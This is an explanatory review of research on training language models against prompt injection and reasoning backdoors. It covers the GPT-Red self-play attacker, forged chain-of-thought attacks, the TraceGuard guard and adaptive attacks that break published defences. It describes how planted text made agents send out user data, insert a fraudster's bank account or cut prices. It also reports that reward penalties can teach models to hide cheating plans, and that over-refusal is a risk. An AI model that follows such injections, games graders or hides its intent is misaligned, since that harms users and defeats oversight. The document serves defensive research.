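In one run, the developer had told the defender to return the first European car brand in the attacker's message. GPT-Red wrote five messages with "Audi" first and "BMW" second, each of which labelled "Audi" as something other than the message. It tried each message five times. Four of the messages produced the wrong answer, "bmw", every time, and the other did so once. GPT-Red then submitted one of the four, and it worked again.

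OpenAI tested how much such feedback helps an attacker on IH-Challenge, a dataset that Guo, Cerón Uribe and colleagues published in March 2026. Each task puts a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, in a high-ranking message and leaves a slot in a lower-ranking message for the attacker to fill. An attacker that revised its drafts after each response got the model to break the rule in more tasks than one that made the same number of independent attempts, and the gap widened with more attempts. The attacker had no special training, so the advantage came from the feedback alone.

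A short program can check whether the defender broke a rule in IH-Challenge, so training on these tasks doesn't depend on a judge model, unlike training in Self-RedTeam. But the attackers learned to exploit the checking programs too. One rule banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked in Chinese for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the reply as a violation. A defender that loses points for this may learn to avoid Chinese, which the developer didn't intend.

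### What each side earns

Direct injections are often zero-sum, while indirect injections usually give the attacker and defender separate rewards. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal within the limits, and the defender for both ignoring the injection and completing the user's task. Requiring the defender to complete the task discourages over-refusal, because a defender that stopped work whenever a web page looked odd would defeat the attack but fail the task.

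For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI added two filters to block ways the attacker might cheat. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only require the defender to translate it or make a similar change, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks than on prompt injections.

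### Signs that the training did not go in circles

In smaller experiments on IH-Challenge, with a small GPT-5 model as the defender, OpenAI checked whether self-play was cycling, in which case later attackers would do well against the latest defender but lose ground against some of the others. It saved versions of both models during training and matched them against each other. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against nearly every saved defender, including old ones.

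The same experiments compared self-play to training against two attackers that didn't learn, one of which could try its attacks on the defender first. Defenders trained by self-play improved fastest and were the most robust to held-out direct injections by the end. The other two attackers also wrote new attacks, so this is OpenAI's best evidence that the attacker's learning matters, though the evidence from AdvGame was more mixed.

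The attacker's success rate dropped when the defender learned to resist one strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker needs more time. A longer run of MART might also have produced new attacks.

### One defender or many

When OpenAI first ran self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An invented example shows why. Suppose that three attacks succeed at these rates against three defenders:

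| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 60% |

An attacker that faces only defender 1 does best by always using A. Reinforcement learning makes A more and more likely, and the attacker eventually stops trying B and C. If it meets all three defenders equally often, using only A succeeds 23% of the time and using only B succeeds 35% of the time. Choosing the right attack for each defender succeeds 60% of the time, so the attacker now benefits from knowing all three attacks. The trial runs let it find out which defender it is facing.

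This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. If a fourth attack succeeded 70% of the time against all of them, the attacker would settle on it instead. OpenAI therefore recommends defenders that are each highly robust to different types of attack. Fake chains of thought resemble this fourth attack because they work reliably against a wide range of models. A varied population can't by itself stop the attacker from overusing them, so the defenders have to learn to resist them.

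To test the idea, OpenAI trained an attacker against nine defenders that stayed fixed. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the other eight. The attacker had evidently adapted to its opponents. But OpenAI doesn't report a count of distinct tactics, like the one Liu and colleagues made for Self-RedTeam, so it is hard to tell how much variety the population added.

Automated attackers have long had this problem. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* observed that they tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that don't work. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addressed it through the attacker's goals and rewards, using a language model to brainstorm goals for the attacker. GPT-Red's variety instead comes largely from its opponents and tasks.

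### A fake chain of thought

Early in training, the attacker simply demanded that the defender ignore its previous instructions. It began writing fake chains of thought only later. A developer writing a fixed list of attacks in advance would probably have left these out, and a short training run would have ended before they appeared.

In one example, the attacker rewrote a search result to contain realistic content followed by text in the style of the defender's private reasoning. In this text, the attacker cited an invented policy, reasoned about what it required and concluded that the next step was to run a command that would send out the user's data. The defender referred to the passage as if it were its own earlier reasoning and ran the command.

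In another example, the attacker's text looked like notes on the job rather than a command. A user asked for a printable agenda for a children's flag-football camp, and the defender searched the web for drills. The attacker's text in the search result included a reminder that the document had to tell parents to send their fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 treated this as a requirement and put the account number in the agenda. GPT-5.6 identified the reminder as a malicious injection and ignored it.

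### Why models mistake it for their own reasoning

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), the outside group that found the attack, propose an explanation in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A language model receives everything as one stream of text, with tags marking which parts come from the system, the user, a tool, the model's reasoning or its replies. Ye and colleagues argue that models mostly ignore these tags and infer the source of a passage from how it sounds, which they call role confusion. In the notation used earlier, the attacker's text belongs to the prompt *x*, but the model treats it as part of its reasoning *r*.

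Their version of the attack, CoT Forgery, needs no training. A helper model sees examples of the target's reasoning and writes a passage in the same style justifying a harmful request. The attacker adds this passage to the request and sends the combined prompt once. On 313 harmful requests, ordinary attacks succeeded against six OpenAI models at most 4% of the time. CoT Forgery succeeded more than 80% of the time against o4-mini and two open models, and 17% to 52% of the time against three GPT-5 models.

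Ye and colleagues then tested which part of the forgery made the attack succeed. They replaced the justification with an absurd one, such as that the user may have help making cocaine because the user is wearing a green shirt. The attack succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible justifications. When they kept the argument but rewrote it in a different style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models evidently responded to the style of the passage and hardly at all to the quality of its argument.

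To look inside the models, the researchers built what they call role probes. They took ordinary web text and put the same passages inside each of the five kinds of tag. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded the text. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. For each token *t*, it gives a number that the researchers call CoTness:

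$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's internal activity at that token. CoTness is the probe's estimated probability that the model represents the token as its own reasoning.

In a short conversation about gardening, the reasoning passages had an average CoTness of 85%. The average was 83% after the researchers removed all the tags and 85% after they marked the whole conversation as the user's text. In the attacks, the forged reasoning averaged 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. Rewriting the forged reasoning in another style lowered its average to 29%.

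CoTness also predicted whether an attack would work. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. But the groups mix original forgeries with rewritten ones, which have lower CoTness and fail more often, so part of the trend repeats the earlier comparison. The change of style could also have weakened the attacks for reasons unrelated to roles.

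A second experiment, with agents, is more convincing. Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages and varied only the surrounding text, which could, for example, state that the command came from the user. The attack succeeded up to 70% of the time when the probe showed that the model represented the command as the user's, and 2% of the time at the lowest probe readings. The relationship held even among attacks that claimed the same source. GPT-Red used a similar false claim against an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It forged details to present its message as an administrator's and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

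Ye and colleagues probed four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their explanation may not hold in full for larger ones. It still raises the most important question about any defence against fake reasoning, which is whether a model resists an injection because it correctly perceives where the text came from or because it has memorised what such attacks look like. Correct perception, unlike memorisation, should also protect against new attacks. Memorisation may make the model distrust its own reasoning, which often looks just like the fake.

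### How OpenAI trained GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6 as a family of three models named Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. None of them appears to have been a defender in the self-play that produced GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the company finished training GPT-Red, then used it to write prompt injections. It added these to the ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning.

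The training of GPT-5.6 seems to have been less dynamic than the self-play. GPT-Red didn't learn from GPT-5.6's progress, and OpenAI doesn't report that GPT-Red wrote new attacks as GPT-5.6 improved. If the attacks were written in advance, this stage was static adversarial training, although with unusually good attacks.

The process is more dynamic over a longer period. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an attacker for its browser agent by the end of 2025. Forerunners of GPT-Red supplied attacks for each new model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper or GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5, which had learned from those forerunners. Each release works like one round of MART, with months between rounds.

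### Robustness after the training

The table shows how often GPT-5.6 resisted different sets of attacks:

| Test | Source of the attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chains of thought | A self-play attacker that specialised in them | 95.9% |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | about 99.95% |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and coding tasks | GPT-Red | over 50%, up to 89% |
| Scenarios from a public injection contest | GPT-Red, with trial runs | over 96% |
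| Original attacks from the same contest | People | 100% |

Sol's figure for direct injections comes from the announcement, which also puts the success rate of fake chains of thought below 10%, consistent with the 95.9% but less precise. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives further figures from an August update to OpenAI's safety report. Indirect injections succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol, the most capable of the three, was slightly easier to attack than the others. The differences are small, but they provide no evidence that a more capable model is automatically safer.

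To build the held-out sets, OpenAI sorted GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked against another model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and all the agentic coding tasks. Resistance in the held-out row is much lower than in the other rows, partly because OpenAI chose some of the attacks for their strength. Even so, the attacks succeeded nearly half the time on the hardest sets.

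These tests show that the training carries over to stronger attacks and to tasks that GPT-5.6 had not practised. They don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists a new kind of attack, which is the stronger of the two senses of "unseen". GPT-Red often writes fake chains of thought, so GPT-5.6 had probably seen many of them in training. To test resistance to a new kind of attack, OpenAI could have removed every fake chain of thought from the training data and then used fake chains of thought to attack the trained model, but it reports no such experiment.

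The responses that OpenAI published don't show whether GPT-5.6 identifies the source of a text or recognises the attack. In several of them, the model writes that the suspicious text came from a tool and is therefore untrusted. This is consistent with identifying the source correctly, but a model that had memorised the usual signs of an attack could write the same sentence. Role probes might distinguish the two, and OpenAI has the access to GPT-5.6's internal activity that they require.

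### How far to trust these figures

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% does not isolate the effect of training on GPT-Red's attacks, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in much more than that training. The test also favours the newer model, because the attacks came from an earlier self-play run that selected those that worked against other models. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would probably find more effective ones.

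The fake chains of thought in this test were also direct injections. OpenAI gives no separate figure for fake chains of thought in search results or emails, where an outsider could plant them without the user's knowledge.

In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red did practise on GPT-5.6, which made the test harder. GPT-Red is also a strong attacker, succeeding against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and could have learned the patterns in them. OpenAI notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not considered. This matters because attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat models with near-perfect test scores, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

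The row for human attacks avoids the problem of a shared attacker, but those attacks were old by then and nobody had aimed them at GPT-5.6. An older test of injections through connected services such as email is even less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of the models, reports a perfect score for Sol on this test, but three earlier models had already scored at least 99.8%.

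OpenAI ran its main robustness tests with the models set to reason at length. For the August report, it tested safety at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use those, but the only injection result in that report comes from the old test of connected services. It is therefore unclear how well GPT-5.6 recognises a fake chain of thought when it does little reasoning of its own.

Over-refusal is also hard to judge from outside, because the announcement gives no figures to support its claim that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't start refusing legitimate requests. The most useful test would use harmless documents that contain reasoning, such as a web page that explains how language models think. A model that had merely learned to distrust text that looks like reasoning might refuse to use them.

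The researchers describe robustness as "far from solved", which fits their own results on the held-out sets.

### An outside test and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued using the method with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79% and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. These scores leave little room to measure further progress with GPT-Red's existing attacks.

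The report also includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its contests in early 2026. At least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded an estimated 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

These figures look much worse than OpenAI's own, but they count something different. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is:

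$$1 - (1 - q)^{15}$$

For Sol, *q* is 3.77% in OpenAI's indirect tests, so the chance is about 44%. Gray Swan's figure of 27.0% is lower, so its attacks were no harder for Sol than GPT-Red's. For Astra, *q* is 0.21% and the chance is about 3%, but Gray Swan found 8.5%, so Astra did worse against Gray Swan's attacks than its score against GPT-Red would suggest.

From Sol to Astra, the success of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell by a factor of 18, while Gray Swan's figure fell by a factor of about three. The threefold drop is good evidence of real progress because OpenAI didn't write those attacks. But the gap between the two drops also suggests that the training protects best against attacks like those it uses, as it did in MART.

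Even the threefold drop may overstate the effect of training, because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The attacks were also older than both models, so the test shows how Astra handles existing attacks but not how it would hold up against someone who had studied it. OpenAI doesn't report which of the attacks, if any, used fake chains of thought.

Another OpenAI test gives more reason for concern about GPT-5.6. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board, where planted messages urged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. Astra sometimes used the board but never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% is a poor guide to how Sol behaves in everyday use. But the messages were instructions from an untrusted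 source, as were GPT-Red's injections, which Sol resisted more than 96% of the time.

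## A separate guard that reads the reasoning: TraceGuard

The defences so far all change the model that does the reasoning. A developer can instead leave that model unchanged and have a second model, a guard, read its chain of thought and block the answer if the reasoning looks corrupt. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, trained small models as guards. A guard with four billion parameters found nearly all the planted errors in their tests, including errors from kinds of attack it had not been trained on. But an attacker who could rewrite the reasoning after each verdict got past it about a quarter of the time.

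A guard also works with a model that the developer can't retrain, such as one rented from another company, as long as that model shows its reasoning. But a guard can only block an answer, whereas a model trained with Critical-CoT usually gives the correct one. Guo and colleagues don't compare the two approaches experimentally.

### What the guard reads and returns

The guard receives the question, the finished chain of thought and the answer. It labels every step as supported or unsupported, explains each label, and ends with a verdict of "benign" or "backdoor". A step is supported if it follows from the question and the steps before it. Any step that relies on an unsupported one is also unsupported, even if its own arithmetic is right.

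In one of the paper's examples, Lizette has 813 stamps, 125 more than Minerva, and the question is how many Minerva has. The reasoning begins correctly with 813 = *M* + 125. Step 3 then gives *M* as 813 + 125, which step 4 evaluates to 938. The correct answer is 688. The guard should mark step 3 as the first unsupported step and step 4 as unsupported because it depends on step 3.

The guard doesn't have to find the trigger, so it could also catch a backdoor with no odd trigger phrase, such as one that adds a false step to the model's reasoning when a question is about medicine doses.

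Guo and colleagues sort attacks by what they do to the reasoning:

- **Fallacy** attacks add a rule or operation that the task doesn't justify, as BadChain does.
- **Latent** attacks switch the model to a different way of reasoning when some hidden condition holds.
- **Post-hoc** attacks fix the answer first and reason backwards from it, or give an answer that doesn't follow from the steps.

Attacks that only make the reasoning longer, like BadThink, are outside the guard's scope, because every step in a needlessly long chain may be valid.

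### Training data and rewards

The training questions came from four public sets of arithmetic and commonsense problems. Guo and colleagues generated sound and corrupted reasoning for these questions, then generated an explanation and a label for each step. Two strong language models checked the labels independently. The researchers kept only the examples that both models accepted, and reviewed a sample of those by hand.

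Fallacy attacks usually corrupt late steps and post-hoc attacks early ones, so a guard could score well from a step's position alone, regardless of its content. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues selected a mix of examples whose first errors came early, in the middle or late.

Training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to reproduce 4,000 labelled examples. A guard with only this training missed the error about the stamps. An analysis of which words drove the decision showed that the harmless opening of step 3, "Using Lizette's known total as the reference base", influenced it more than the wrong plus sign did.

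The second stage uses GRPO. Each attempt is an audit of one chain of thought, and its reward has four parts. They cover the format, the verdict, the labels on the steps, and whether the verdict agrees with those labels. Write *P* for the set of steps that the guard flags and *T* for the set that is truly unsupported. The reward for the labels is:

$$r_{\text{step}} = a\,|P \cap T| \;-\; b\,|T \setminus P| \;-\; c\,|P \setminus T|$$

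The first term counts the steps that the guard flags correctly, the second those that it misses and the third those that it flags by mistake. Guo and colleagues set both penalties, *b* and *c*, to 2. If *a* is 1 (an invented value), four audits of the stamp problem would earn:

| Steps flagged | Reward for the labels |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 2 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 3 only | −1 |
| None | −4 |

A guard rewarded only for its verdict would get the same reward for each of the top three audits, since all three correctly conclude that the reasoning is corrupt. The extra term also rewards it for finding the right steps. After this stage, the guard flagged step 3. When the researchers hid the words that state how the two stamp counts are related, its margin in favour of "unsupported" fell from 12.62 to 1.25, so in this case the guard was using the relevant evidence.

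TraceGuard's training is static by the definition used here, because no attacker writes new corrupted reasoning as the guard improves. The second stage makes training harder by concentrating on examples the guard keeps getting wrong, but GRPO generates only new audits of existing examples.

### How well it detects corrupted reasoning

The test set has 4,100 examples in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. Under the main measure, a verdict counts as correct only if the guard also labelled every step correctly. The table gives this score for each kind of attack, averaged over the three subjects. The score combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. The last column gives the share of clean examples that the guard judged correctly by the same rule.

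| Guard | Latent | Fallacy | Post-hoc | Clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 50.7% | 69.1% | 60.8% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | 61.6% | 66.1% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, TraceGuard | 91.0% | 94.4% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, untrained | 32.2% | 42.2% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Chain-of-Scrutiny prompt | 76.4% | 79.8% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TraceGuard | 96.2% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
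| GPT-5.6 Terra, instructions only | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The training helped both models considerably without making them worse at judging clean reasoning. The trained 4B model beat the untrained 20B model by a wide margin, but the strict measure exaggerates that gap. A guard that labels each step correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets all seven steps of a chain right only 70% of the time. An operator who wants to block bad answers needs only the right verdict, which a guard can reach even with one step mislabeled. The untrained models may therefore be better at blocking than the table suggests.

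GPT-5.6 Terra scored nearly 100% with instructions alone, so a developer who can afford a strong model may not need to train a guard. TraceGuard's benefit is making a small, private model almost as good. However, Terra's score may be inflated. It generated the reasoning for one of the paper's other experiments, and if it also helped build the main test set, it was partly judging its own output.

Some of the corrupted reasoning is also easy to spot. One post-hoc example opens with "I will aim to conclude with answer E and then justify it", a sentence that a competent attacker would leave out. The guard accepted this step as a statement of the plan and detected the attack three steps later. The researchers generated these chains to imitate known attacks, so the results may not apply to reasoning from a model with a real backdoor.

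### False alarms and cost

The second training stage reduced the false alarm rate, the share of clean chains that the guard flags as corrupt. The rate fell from 9.1% to 7.0% for Qwen3-4B, from 18.7% to 12.0% for a 7B DeepSeek model, and from 22.3% to 14.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. Guo and colleagues also report a rate of 3.7% for Qwen3-4B, apparently measured during training.

These false alarm rates are high for a guard that checks every answer, because most answers aren't under attack. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are corrupt and the guard catches all of them. At a rate of 7%, it would also block about 700 good answers, so only one blocked answer in 71 would be corrupt. At 3.7%, it would be one in 38. An operator would probably have to send flagged answers to a stronger model for a second check.

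Each guard needs about 25 gigabytes of memory and can run on a single consumer graphics card. The guards begin to respond within 28 to 43 milliseconds, compared with 622 milliseconds for GPT-5.6 Terra over the internet. But a fast start matters little here, because the answer has to wait until the guard has checked every step and given its verdict. Guo and colleagues don't report how long a whole audit takes.

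OpenAI uses a related approach on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

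### Attacks, subjects and writers absent from training

To test the guard on new kinds of attack, Guo and colleagues trained another set of guards only on latent attacks and clean reasoning. The Qwen3-4B version scored 93.1% on fallacy attacks and 93.9% on post-hoc attacks, about a point below the guard trained on all three attack types. This test is closer to the stronger sense of "unseen" than any of the Critical-CoT experiments.

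The result is still weaker than it looks. The same guard scored only 89.0% on latent attacks, the one kind it was trained on, so the two new kinds were probably easier to detect. All three kinds are also similar for the guard to detect, because each involves a step that doesn't follow from the ones before it, and the same pipeline wrote them all about the same sorts of question.

A change of subject could lower the score far more. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on commonsense questions, its strict score fell by 48.4 points to 48.5% on symbolic puzzles, but by only 7.4 points on arithmetic. Critical-CoT showed no such drop between arithmetic and commonsense questions. Its task is easier because a step that the trigger adds at the end is conspicuous in any subject, whereas a guard needs enough knowledge of the subject to judge whether a step follows logically.

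The guard's score also depends on which model wrote the reasoning. Qwen3-4B, trained on 2,000 examples written by GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 82.5% on new reasoning by Terra but 72.4% on reasoning by Qwen-Plus, which was not in its training data. Replacing half the examples with reasoning by a DeepSeek model raised the score on Qwen-Plus's reasoning to 76.4%. A company that buys a guard to monitor another developer's model should therefore test it on that model's reasoning first.

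### An attacker who learns from the verdicts

Guo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. Another language model rewrote the corrupted reasoning up to 20 times, and its only feedback was whether the guard accepted each version. Every rewrite had to keep the same corruption and wrong answer. All the attempts started from reasoning chains that the guard had judged without error.

Training reduced the attacker's success rate from 80.0% to 26.7% of runs against the Qwen3-4B guard, and from 88.0% to 37.9% against the Llama guard. But a guard that still fails in more than a quarter of runs can't be the only protection. The attacker's success rate against the Llama guard stopped rising after eight attempts, which suggests that this attacker had no new methods left to try, but a better attacker might have more.

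In a second test, the attacker could see the guard's internal calculations and used them to optimise a string of gibberish added to the reasoning. This worked at most 2.2% of the time. The attack was weaker than the first despite the greater access, probably because gibberish is easier to notice than a well-phrased false step, so the low figure is weak evidence about the guard's worst case.

*MirageBackdoor* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to reason correctly but give the attacker's answer whenever the backdoor's trigger appears, so a guard has no faulty step to find. But TraceGuard also receives the answer, and its post-hoc category covers answers that don't follow from the steps. It could catch this attack by comparing the answer with the last step, though a much simpler program could do the same.

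### Training a guard against a generator

The rewrites that fooled TraceGuard would make good training examples, since each is a corrupted chain that the current guard accepts. Guo and colleagues don't train on them, but an earlier guard learned from its mistakes in a similar way. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier called DuoGuard together with a generator trained to fool it. DuoGuard was built to judge whether a text is harmful, and it doesn't check whether one reasoning step follows from another.

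Each round goes as follows:

1. The generator takes a text already labelled safe or harmful and writes eight new versions in a chosen language. The new versions should deserve the same label.
2. The classifier labels them.
3. The versions that the classifier gets wrong go into its training data, and the researchers retrain it from scratch on everything collected so far.
4. The generator learns by DPO to prefer the versions that fooled the classifier to those that didn't.

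In theory, the two models play this game:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(\ell \mid \tilde{x})\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In the formula:

- θ and φ are the parameters of the classifier and the generator.
- $\tilde{x}$ is a text by the generator, and ℓ is its correct label.
- $p_\theta(\ell \mid \tilde{x})$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If it is 0.9, the generator earns 0.11. If it is 0.1, the generator earns 2.30.
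- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and β sets how much this costs.

Deng and colleagues prove that the two sides converge to a Nash equilibrium for a suitable β, which is more than Liu and colleagues show for Self-RedTeam. But the proof assumes that each side can choose any probabilities and always find its best response, and real networks can't do either. The actual procedure also keeps old examples, unlike the game in the proof, which probably helps prevent the training from cycling.

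DuoGuard, which has half a billion parameters, averaged 74.9% on six English safety tests. LlamaGuard3, which is 16 times its size, averaged 63.4%, though it did better on two of the six. DuoGuard's largest gains over the rounds came in Spanish and German, which made up only about a tenth of the original data, so much of the benefit may come from having more text in those languages. The main experiments don't compare DuoGuard with a classifier trained on the same amount of text from a fixed generator, so they don't measure how much the adaptation adds.

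A version for reasoning would need a generator that inserts one false step into a sound chain. Recording which step was changed would provide the correct labels without separate annotation. The system would also need to check that the changed step is really false, because otherwise the generator could succeed by writing a valid step and labeling it false.

### Keeping the verdict out of the model's reward

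A developer with a good guard might want to use it in training too, and take reward away from the reasoning model whenever the guard flags its reasoning. An invented example shows the danger. A model can solve a coding task honestly 60% of the time, or it can cheat and always pass the tests. Passing earns 1 point, and a plan to cheat that the guard finds in the reasoning costs 2:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
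|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Cheats and writes the plan in its reasoning | −1 |
| Cheats without writing the plan | 1 |

Under the penalty, open cheating earns less reward than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it in the reasoning earns the most. If the model ever does this during training, reinforcement learning will make it more common, and the guard will find no sign of cheating in the reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that optimising the reasoning to meet set criteria doesn't remove all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent" (quoted by thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*).

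OpenAI has since made this a rule for its training. Guidelines it published in September 2026 say that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Monitors may still read the reasoning and can pause a training run, but they don't set the reward. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

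The rule is easy to break by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the research organisation Redwood Research, describes how graders could see the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI argued that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and the review mostly agrees with its analysis. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos. These cases suggest that a little exposure does limited harm, but they don't show that deliberate, constant pressure would be safe.

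Guo and colleagues use TraceGuard in a way that avoids the problem. Their rewards depend on the guard's audit of the reasoning, but they don't train the inspected model on the guard's verdict. A guard can also help train the reasoning model without grading its reasoning, as in Self-ReSET.

Thought Purity's reward for warning tags is a harder case, because the tags are part of the model's own reasoning. The model has less incentive to hide something, since the false step comes from an attacker's prompt and the model loses no reward by pointing it out. The greater risk is that operators would learn little from the tags, as with the responses that contained the warning and then the attacker's answer.

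The risk of hiding would grow if the backdoor were in the model's parameters, or if the model benefited from the false step. The model could then get the reward by tagging a harmless step and leaving the real one unmarked. A developer can reduce both risks by moving the warning from the reasoning to the final output, where the training program can check it against the trigger's known position and penalize false alarms. Training then doesn't reward the reasoning, and a separate guard can still read it.

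## Attackers who know the defence: activation consistency training under test

A defence can block nearly every attack from a stored list and still fail against someone who studies it and looks for a new one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 published defences this way, including three that rely on training. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained new attackers against each model they defended. Activation consistency training stopped most jailbreaks, but prompt injections still often succeeded.

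### Why a stored list says so little

Write $s_\theta(a)$ for the probability that attack *a* succeeds against a model with parameters θ. A test on a stored list of *n* attacks measures an average, but an attacker who can experiment looks for the maximum:

$$\text{stored list: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_\theta(a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{adaptive attacker: } \max_{a}\, s_\theta(a)$$

Suppose a model blocks 49 of 50 stored attacks and always fails against the other one. The attack success rate on the test is then 2%, but an attacker who finds the attack that works can repeat it and succeed every time. The attacker can also try attacks that aren't on the list. Stored attacks usually come from work on older models, and the developers may have trained the new model on the same attacks or similar ones.

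Adaptive attackers don't need to see the model's parameters. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a built-in adaptive attacker, assumes an attacker who learns only whether an injection worked, for example because a payment arrives. With that feedback alone, the attacker can keep improving the injection against a defended agent.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues used four types of attack: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes variations, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They chose the type that looked most promising for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

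| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, every case for the other |

The three trained defences did no better than the rest. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity on harmful requests, failed on 100% of the jailbreak tests. StruQ, which fine-tunes a model to ignore instructions inside a marked data section, failed in every case tested. Meta SecAlign, which trains on preferred and rejected responses, had let through 2% of the stored attacks on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that use tools, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Many of the successful attacks on trained models imitated system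 messages, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's source from its style.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced real robustness. The evidence for the second claim comes from image classifiers, and the claim applies only to the kinds of attack that the search included. They didn't test a language model trained by self-play. One result also suggests that an adversarial objective isn't enough. The attack got past Data Sentinel, one of the two defences that rely on a secret, every time, even though its developers had tuned its detector with a min-max objective.

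Knowing the defence helped attackers but wasn't always necessary. Attacks on MELON, the other secret-based defence, succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked and 95% with full knowledge. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together broke all of them. A low success rate for an automated attacker is therefore only a lower bound on what a determined person could do.

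### Teaching a model to treat a disguised prompt like a plain one

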